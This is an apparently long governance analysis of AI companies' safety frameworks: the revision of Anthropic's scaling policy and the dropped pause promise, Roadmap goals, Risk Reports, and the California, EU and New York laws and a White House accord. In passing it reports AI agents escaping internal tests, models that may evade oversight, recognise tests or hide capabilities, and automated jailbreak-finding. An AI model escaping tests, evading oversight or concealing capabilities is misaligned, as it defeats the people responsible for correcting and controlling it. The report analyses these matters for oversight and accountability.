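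### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, goes further than Anthropic's announcement. He thinks such promises were a mistake even apart from the slow progress of regulation, because nobody can predict well enough which safeguards will matter. A firm promise helps keep the company from doing the wrong thing if it guessed correctly, but otherwise makes it harder to change course and do what's right.

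Karnofsky gives security as an example. The old policy led Anthropic to focus on preventing the theft of model weights. He thinks some of this was worthwhile, but worries that it drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks. Preparing for ASL-4 was worse, in his account, because the goals were so remote that staff could either gamble on unlikely solutions or improve security gradually and hope the deadline never came. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals because people will organise their work around them.

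Karnofsky's second argument concerns honesty. Under the old rules, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have had to stop development. He says this created great pressure to find that models fell below the threshold or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expected the pressure to grow. A Risk Report carries no such penalty, so its writers can admit that a risk is high.

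Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would help. He believes some companies close behind the leader would treat it as an opportunity, and the public might see it as a false alarm because the evidence is so ambiguous. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's view to TIME, as Mowshowitz reports: "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't trust anyone to define them in advance.

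### The critics' case

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic should not pause merely because an old document required it, and he thanks the company for announcing the change before it broke the rule. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable". Both still complain that Anthropic benefited from a promise it then withdrew.

People had relied on that promise. When a critic wrote that the first version didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the document. Habryka says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher in AI governance, accuses Anthropic of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about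 safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, concedes much of this. He thinks the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He agrees that the policy played some role in recruitment. But he rejects the charge about regulation, saying the early commitments were meant to make binding rules more likely by testing them first.

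The critics' second point is that a promise matters only when a precaution becomes expensive, since a company needs no promise to take a precaution it already wants to take. If the company can drop the precaution at that point, the promise never constrained it. Mowshowitz therefore objects to Anthropic calling its new provisions "commitments" and suggests "intending" instead. In a follow-up post, he still expects the new policy and Roadmap to have some influence on what Anthropic does. He also promises to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The closest Anthropic has come is a six-week training delay, announced in November.

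Chris Painter of METR worried that danger might rise gradually under the new policy, with no moment at which anyone feels obliged to act. Under the old policy, a single finding could stop development.

### Was the policy always open to revision?

Anthropic's defenders reply that the company never gave up the right to change the policy. This is true, and the exception for careless rivals made the promises conditional from the start. The critics who believed that Anthropic had bound itself permanently were relying more on what employees told them than on the policy's text.

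But the exception doesn't cover what Anthropic did. It applied when another developer was passing a threshold without adequate safeguards and putting the world at serious risk. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule in advance instead of invoking the exception. Mowshowitz notes that the new policy allows Anthropic to cross a threshold first, while the old clause let it follow a careless rival.

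Anthropic can have the right to revise a promise and still give people who relied on it reason to complain. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave, and he points out that he began pushing for the revision about a year before it was made. That shows the company took the change seriously, but it doesn't help someone who joined in 2024 because of the old promise.

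### GovAI's assessment

GovAI viewed version 3.0 negatively at first but became more positive. It saw three options for Anthropic. The company could keep the promise and pause, but it might then fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when necessary, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and be more transparent. GovAI preferred the third option, partly because it already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

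GovAI still considers the loss of the pause promise serious. A company that broke such a promise would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators, and GovAI doubts that a company admitting to high risk in a Risk Report would face the same pressure. It also worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

GovAI's most useful criticism is that Anthropic could have made stronger commitments that didn't depend on what its rivals did. For example, it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain level. Neither commitment would let a careless competitor take the lead, so the argument against pausing alone can't explain why Anthropic left them out.

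### The Roadmap's record

Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to the Roadmap and archives the original wording in *Previous goals*, so readers can compare what it aimed for with what it did.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report internally on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
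| Plan a research environment with extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met, in Anthropic's view, by a framework dated June |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
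| Outdo bug-bounty participants at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal has the best evidence behind it. Anthropic compared its automated system with human participants on eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. However, the comparison didn't cover chemical weapons, which were part of the goal, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

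In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of one goal, the secure research environment, by four and a half months to work on broader security improvements, which it expected to do more good. This looks like a real change of priorities rather than an excuse, since broader security was already a Roadmap goal. By October, Anthropic had listed the controls it would need and built prototypes to measure how much those controls would slow its work, but it had done little on the physical security that the project was also meant to simulate.

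Anthropic came closest to missing its goal for the constitution, a public document describing how it wants Claude to behave. It kept the document up to date and used it in its alignment tests, as planned. It also checked a sample of training data for conflicts with the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which is a sensible reason. However, Anthropic admitted that it had tested its own arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended, and it gave no reason. It retired the goal eighteen days after the target date.

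Anthropic could meet the policy goal more easily because it only had to publish something. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models, bring in external evaluators and disclose risks and incidents. By October it thought this wasn't enough, because the framework focused on blocking dangerous releases, not on the speed of development. It now aims to publish a proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December and, by 15 January, either a proposal on pace or an explanation of why it decided against one. These goals partly answer GovAI's complaint that a company that blames collective action problems should push harder for regulation.

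None of the completed goals required Anthropic to hold back a model. Two larger goals will be more demanding. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI systems to search them for threats. By 1 July, it aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements.

### The first test of the new rules

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 and another in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. This argument is much closer to a safety case than a finding that safeguards are "sufficient".

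METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research and had access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the research threshold already. METR was therefore publicly questioning one of the company's most important judgements, a kind of outside scrutiny the old policy had never required.

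However, readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR published a related study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to state its conclusions about risk and to report that the redactions existed.

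Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended filing for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting progress to double.

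Under the 2025 policy, a finding that a model had reached AI R&D-5 would have required stronger safeguards, or a pause until they were ready. Under the current policy, the finding brings Appendix A closer to applying, but Anthropic does not have to delay unless its competitors also fit one of the two descriptions. It is also unclear whether the next Risk Report must go to an external reviewer, because that rule applies to reports covering a highly capable *model*, and Anthropic has not said that any existing model qualifies.

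Critics can say that Anthropic removed its most important rule less than nine months before it might have had to obey it. Karnofsky's supporters can say that Anthropic admitted to crossing the line because doing so no longer forced it to stop. Another possible reason for the admission is that a company selling shares has to tell investors about significant risks, whatever its safety policy requires.

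### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement would disappear if both sides knew how rivals respond when one company pauses alone. If rivals slow down too, or if governments take notice, Anthropic's old promise was valuable. If rivals speed up, Anthropic was right to drop it. The pauses of summer 2026 don't settle this, because OpenAI and Anthropic were each reacting to incidents involving their own models. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 shows that rivals will copy a document, but pausing is a much greater sacrifice.

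The two sides also disagree about whether public goals motivate a company as much as the threat of a pause does. Karnofsky believes the old policy worked mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders cared about the target, and that embarrassment is still a strong incentive. Mowshowitz expects less investment in safeguards if missing a goal no longer triggers a pause. The jailbreak result supports Karnofsky's view, and the constitution goal supports Mowshowitz's. The two large security goals due in 2027 will be better evidence because they compete more directly with product work for people and time.

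So far, the evidence on whether the old rules distorted Anthropic's risk assessments is mostly Karnofsky's own account of the pressure he felt. An outside reviewer with access to the internal drafts from 2025 could compare how staff described borderline models before and after the rewrite.

Neither side has shown whether Anthropic could have reached Security Level 4 in time. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers within about two years without a pause or something close to one. If he is right, Anthropic would have had to either pause or break its old promise. If a determined effort could have succeeded, the promise might have led the company to make one, as it did with ASL-3. Anthropic built prototypes of a high-security research environment to measure the burden of such security, and publishing the results would help answer the question.

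## Who can waive or rewrite a requirement, and what the law adds

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause without needing approval from a regulator or court. AI companies write their own frameworks, interpret them in each case, and can replace them. Laws in California and the European Union now limit that freedom, and a New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two state laws mostly require a company to follow its own framework, while the EU also sets its own standards.

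### Finding who can set a requirement aside

A requirement can stop applying without anyone breaking it. To find out who could bring this about, look in the framework for the person or body that can:

- decide whether a model has met the trigger
- accept the risk that remains after safeguards
- interpret unclear wording
- change the text

For example, OpenAI requires misuse protections before it releases a model at its High level. That rule does not apply if someone finds that the model is below High, and it is easy to satisfy if someone accepts weak safeguards as sufficient.

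At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, so the chief executive can overrule it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and an appendix to the framework lets the board reverse the chief executive. But a release doesn't have to wait for the board's approval, so the directors can stop one only if they learn of a problem in time and choose to step in.

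OpenAI's directors also have duties from outside the framework. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group considers the most important to be a rule that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security. Under Delaware's statement, the committee can also halt a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would permit. OpenAI can't remove these powers by editing its framework, but they belong to the directors, and the framework gives the first decision to the chief executive or a delegate.

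At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision only afterwards, unless a comparison with rivals' models plays a major role in it. However, the Trust would eventually select a majority of the directors, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which describes it as five people with no financial stake in the company.

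The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves development and deployment decisions, and receives reports of possible violations. An employee who thinks the officer has read a rule too loosely might therefore have to complain to the officer. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this by sending complaints about the officer to the board. In March 2026, Anthropic announced more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

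Google doesn't say who makes up its "appropriate governance function", but G42's 2025 framework gives oversight to a Frontier AI Governance Board of four senior staff, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. Despite its name, this is a committee of managers, not part of the board of directors.

#### Officers, auditors and challengers

Other high-risk industries usually divide these jobs among people with different interests. A chief risk officer is an executive whose main duty is managing risk rather than launching products. Internal auditors check whether staff follow the rules and normally report to the board. A challenge function is a person or group that argues against a decision before the company makes it.

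In the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for a similar position, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. The frameworks also tended not to make clear who had the final decision or a veto. This weakens the role of anyone appointed to challenge decisions, because they need to know whether their objection can stop one.

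A company may have such people even if its framework doesn't mention them. Large companies often have internal auditors for their accounts, for example. But outsiders can't assume that those auditors also check AI safety unless the framework gives them that role.

### Changing the text

Executives also have most of the control over amendments. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation. The recommendation then goes through the usual approval process, so the chief executive can approve a change to the rules that limit the chief executive. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a stricter process, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. At G42, the Frontier AI Governance Board proposes changes and a committee of senior executives approves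 them.

Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) agreed to publicly announce and explain any changes to their approaches, but the commitments set no deadline for doing so. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

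Anthropic does better than most at giving reasons. It keeps its old versions online, publishes marked-up comparisons for most of them, and explains each revision. But it gives almost no notice. Every version from 2.1 to 3.3 took effect on the date of its public explanation, so employees, customers and officials could object only after the new rules applied.

None of these procedures stops a company from changing a rule just before it would apply. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it activated it. It gave a reason, and the change may have been right, but a company under commercial pressure could use the same procedure to make a worse change. A company could reduce this risk by letting stricter rules take effect at once but delaying weaker ones by 60 days, or applying them only to models whose testing has not yet begun. It could then still fix a flawed test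 quickly, but it couldn't weaken a rule to let a particular launch go ahead.

### California: publish a framework and follow it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must:

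1. publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and risks from internal use
2. follow that framework
3. publish a report when it releases a new frontier model
4. report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days
5. publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification

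The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to do these things for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is.

SB 53 specifies which topics a company must address but leaves the content largely to the company. For example, a company must describe how it defines dangerous capabilities, but it could set its thresholds so high that no model reaches them for years. The law therefore makes few precautions mandatory by itself, but it does give a company's firm promises legal force. Before 2026, a company that broke a "we will" clause risked mainly embarrassment, but now the state can also sue it.

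The size of the fine a company risks is uncertain because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Suppose a company promises to keep a misuse filter running but leaves it off for 40 days. If that is one violation, the maximum fine is $1 million, but if each day is a separate violation, it is $40 million.

The rule on amendments is also weak because it gives a company 30 days after a change to publish it. A company could weaken a clause on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new text four weeks later. Doing so might still violate SB 53, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, since leaving the old version online could count as one. Requiring companies to publish changes before they take effect would have removed this uncertainty.

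### The European Union: a framework that must meet a standard

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They can show compliance by signing and following the Code of Practice. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

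The Code is much more specific than SB 53 about what a framework must contain. A signatory has to define and justify measurable tiers of risk, describe the safeguards needed at each tier, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. It must also explain who is responsible for each part of the work and how advice from outsiders, including governments, affects its decisions. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. That requirement probably explains why manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's legal document a year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

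The Code also controls amendments more closely. Signatories assess their frameworks at least once a year, record how and why they changed them, and give the regulator an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming an update. If a company weakens a rule, the regulator therefore learns of it soon after the change is adopted, though the public may see less.

Companies still choose their own safeguards and decide what level of risk is acceptable, but unlike in California, the regulator can disagree with them. The European Commission's AI Office has held enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It can demand documents, test models, require a company to reduce a risk and restrict a model's sale. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever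 is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### New York: a ban that became a duty to publish

New York's RAISE Act came close to setting a precaution itself. The bill that state legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could have broken this rule while following its own framework. The maximum fines would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

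Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. From 1 January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish a framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fines are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California, New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers and report on them each year. A specialised office could notice vague or broken promises sooner than an attorney general who has to enforce all of state law.

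### The White House Joint Commitment

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Instead, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that the White House calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September 2026. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and a separate internal team to check that those controls work. An independent external auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

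The accord is a closer match than either state law for the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. If all six companies did what it describes, each would have an internal checking team that reports to a board committee. The accord also covers training, a stage for which many frameworks have few firm rules.

The commitments are easy to weaken, though. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI, but he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the agreement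 was "a start".

At first the accord had no dates. In early December the companies and the government agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
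| End of January 2027 | Put its own minimum standards for the controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since reporters can ask on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. They also write the minimum standards themselves, so an auditor might confirm that a company meets a standard too low to matter.

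Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the question is fair because a company can choose an auditor that depends on its fees. For external reviews, Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose success depends entirely on such clients. The signatories could adopt a similar rule for the accord.

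In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions about AI governance unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, takes the opposite view. Duball reports that he told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

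The next table compares the accord with the three laws.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Does it set the precautions? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Mostly no; the company must follow its own framework | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Partly; it requires companies to reduce risks, but they choose how | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
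| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Mostly no; the company must follow its own framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Joint Commitment | Signed in September 2026 | Partly; it calls for controls and audits, but companies write the standards | None |

### Which of OpenAI's two frameworks binds?

OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. One OpenAI company is responsible for compliance in the United States, and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is responsible in the EU.

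In California, the duty to follow a published framework therefore applies most clearly to this newer document. The older Preparedness Framework still has some legal weight. OpenAI says the two "together describe" its practices, and the newer document refers to an appendix of the older one for who decides on deployment. A lawyer could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the legal framework. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers a company's general statements about managing catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would risk breaking the law if it claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it.

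Only the Preparedness Framework requires a halt to further development at the Critical level. The governance framework describes much the same level of hacking ability as Tier 3 but doesn't require a halt. It says that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development". A reader can infer that development should otherwise stop, but the governance framework doesn't say so.

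The governance framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they evade oversight. OpenAI's strictest rule, which was at issue when the company paused work on Astra, is therefore in the document that the law covers least.

OpenAI can also change its Preparedness Framework, which it is now revising, more freely than its governance framework. When it makes material changes to the governance framework, it must inform a board committee and the Irish company's directors, and publish its reasons within 30 days. It promises to present the changes to the directors "for oversight", but doesn't promise to obtain their approval. The Preparedness Framework has no comparable deadline.

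Separating the two frameworks has one advantage for safety. OpenAI's competitor clause appears only in the Preparedness Framework, so if OpenAI used the clause to relax a safeguard, it would still have to keep its promises in the governance framework.

Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. Two months later, it dropped the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. Whether a court could enforce a clause may therefore depend on which document a company has designated for legal purposes.

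### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

If the law punishes a company for breaking its own rules, the company has a reason to write rules too vague to break. Suppose one company promises that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past its safeguards will succeed, and another promises "appropriate" safeguards. Tests then show that 3% of attempts succeed at both companies. The first has broken its framework and may be fined, while the second can say it complied, even though its safeguards are no better.

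The evidence is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. xAI removed the numerical targets from the risk-management chapter of its framework in 2026, after SB 53 took effect. But xAI had already replaced "would" with "may" by August 2025, before California passed the law, so something else must explain that change.

OpenAI is a better comparison because it wrote the Preparedness Framework for its own purposes and the governance framework for regulators. The Preparedness Framework lists security practices that OpenAI "will require". The governance framework offers a "non-exhaustive list" of security measures and leaves out the explicit halt. It is more precise about procedure, with yearly assessments, a check every six months on whether reports need updating, and named legal entities. OpenAI has been more exact where the laws require it than where they leave the choice to the company.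 This is what the incentive would produce, though OpenAI's lawyers could have had other reasons, such as keeping a legal document short.

Fines alone can't be a strong motive in California. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of $20 billion in revenue, and less than the cost of many safety tests. Companies may be more afraid of a public finding that they broke a promise, or of private lawsuits that use the finding as evidence. They also have some reasons to be specific, because customers and recruits may trust a clear promise more, and a company with vague rules can't easily show a regulator that it took reasonable care.

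The incentive is weaker in the EU because a vague framework can itself fall short of the Code. A signatory that wrote only "appropriate safeguards" would not have described the measures for each tier, and the AI Office could ask for more. California could do something similar without choosing the safeguards itself, for instance by requiring every framework to state a measurable target for each major risk. Companies could still set easy targets, but the public could compare them.

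### The first test of the EU's powers

How far the EU's stronger powers reach depends on whether they cover internal tests, like the ones OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped from in the summer. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into both companies. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent them requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

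On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc, the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any organisations based in the EU. By 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or imposed a fine.

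Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Signatories to the Code are expected to assess risk throughout a model's life, which supports that argument. However, the Code is only a way of showing compliance with the Act, so it can't extend the Act to exempt activities. The Commission would have a stronger case over any model that was already on the market when the company tested it.

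If the exemption applies, the EU could punish a company for releasing a dangerous model but not for letting one escape from a test. California's law has much smaller fines but explicitly covers risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight. A company whose unreleased model escaped could then face a claim in California but not in the EU, if it had promised in its own framework to do something that would have prevented the escape.

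## Whether companies kept their commitments

California can sue a company for breaking its own framework, but someone first has to show that the company broke it. That can be hard, because the company may have rewritten the commitment shortly before the alleged breach, may interpret it differently from its critics, or may do the promised work where outsiders can't see it.

### A method for judging a promise

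Start with the promise as the company worded it on the day it fell due. A conditional promise falls due when its trigger occurs, so the right text may be a version that the company has since replaced. Then find out what the company did by that date, and note whether the evidence comes from the company or from someone else. The result belongs in one of four classes:

- **Kept:** the evidence shows that the company did what the text required.
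- **Broken:** the promise still applied, and the company did not do it.
- **Changed before it fell due:** the company removed or weakened the promise before it would have applied.
- **Impossible to check from outside:** the public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

The third class is necessary because a company can drop a promise in April and do what it prohibited in July without breaking a commitment, even though anyone who relied on the promise in March has lost its protection. Some changes correct mistakes, so it helps to record the company's reason for the change and how soon the promise would have applied.

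The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the AI Seoul Summit allow a signatory to weaken a safeguard if it explains the change publicly. Weakening one silently breaks the commitment.

Some commitments must be split into parts before anyone can classify them, because outsiders may be able to confirm that a company's safeguards exist but not that they are sufficient.

### The 2023 White House commitments

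The most thorough test so far concerns an agreement older than most safety frameworks. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed to:

1. test their models by attacking them, known as red-teaming
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
3. protect the weights of unreleased models
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
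5. mark AI-generated audio and images
6. report publicly on their models' abilities and limits
7. research risks to society
8. help with society's greatest challenges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House text of the commitments. The promise about weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

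The researchers then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 by hand, with an AI search tool as a supplement. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so many of these judgements were not obvious. The whole team discussed each disagreement before settling the score.

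| Company | Score | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | July 2023 |
| Google | 76.7% | July 2023 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | July 2023 |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% | July 2023 |
| IBM | 53.3% | September 2023 |
| Adobe, NVIDIA, Salesforce | 50.0% | September 2023 |
| Cohere | 43.3% | September 2023 |
| Inflection | 36.7% | July 2023 |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% | September 2023 |
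| Apple | 13.3% | July 2024 |

(Wang and colleagues print 36.7% for Adobe, but their averages add up only if Adobe scored 50%.)

Companies scored 53.3% on average, and none had a perfect score. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that joined in September. The two extra months can't explain much of that gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. If so, a company may have scored high because it was already doing what it promised, rather than because the promise changed its behaviour.

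#### The strongest and weakest areas

The highest average was 92.2%, for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many companies earned full marks because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make them still averaged 83.9%, although Apple scored 0%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored 0%, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each scored 66.7%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because only five companies scored above 0% and none scored above 66.7%, so the average can't be higher than 21%. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats.

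Among the averages highlighted in the study, the next lowest was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Eight companies scored 0%. This is surprising because a company that wants people to claim a reward has good reason to advertise it.

The results on sharing information were uneven. All 16 companies met the indicator for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly documented arrangements to share non-public information with the government, which they did by giving the institute access to their models.

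#### What a zero means

A score of 0 can mean that a company broke its promise or that outsiders can't check whether it kept it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence, and a detailed account of security could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security. The others could probably say more without helping a thief.

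A score of 1 is also limited evidence, because it relies on the company's own account. The White House text was vague in places, so the researchers gave credit for modest steps. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Some companies made commitments that hardly suited them, such as promises about model weights from companies that mostly don't develop models.

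Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, fit each company's role, and require a public report, for example after six months.

### The Seoul commitments

One of the Seoul commitments is easier to judge because it had a deadline. Signatories had to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, gives the date as 10 February 2025. Some companies may have had little time to prepare, since the British government's AI Seoul Summit page last added signatories on 7 February.

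METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks and separately names signatories that had not published one. The table sorts the companies as far as public records allow.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before signing | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
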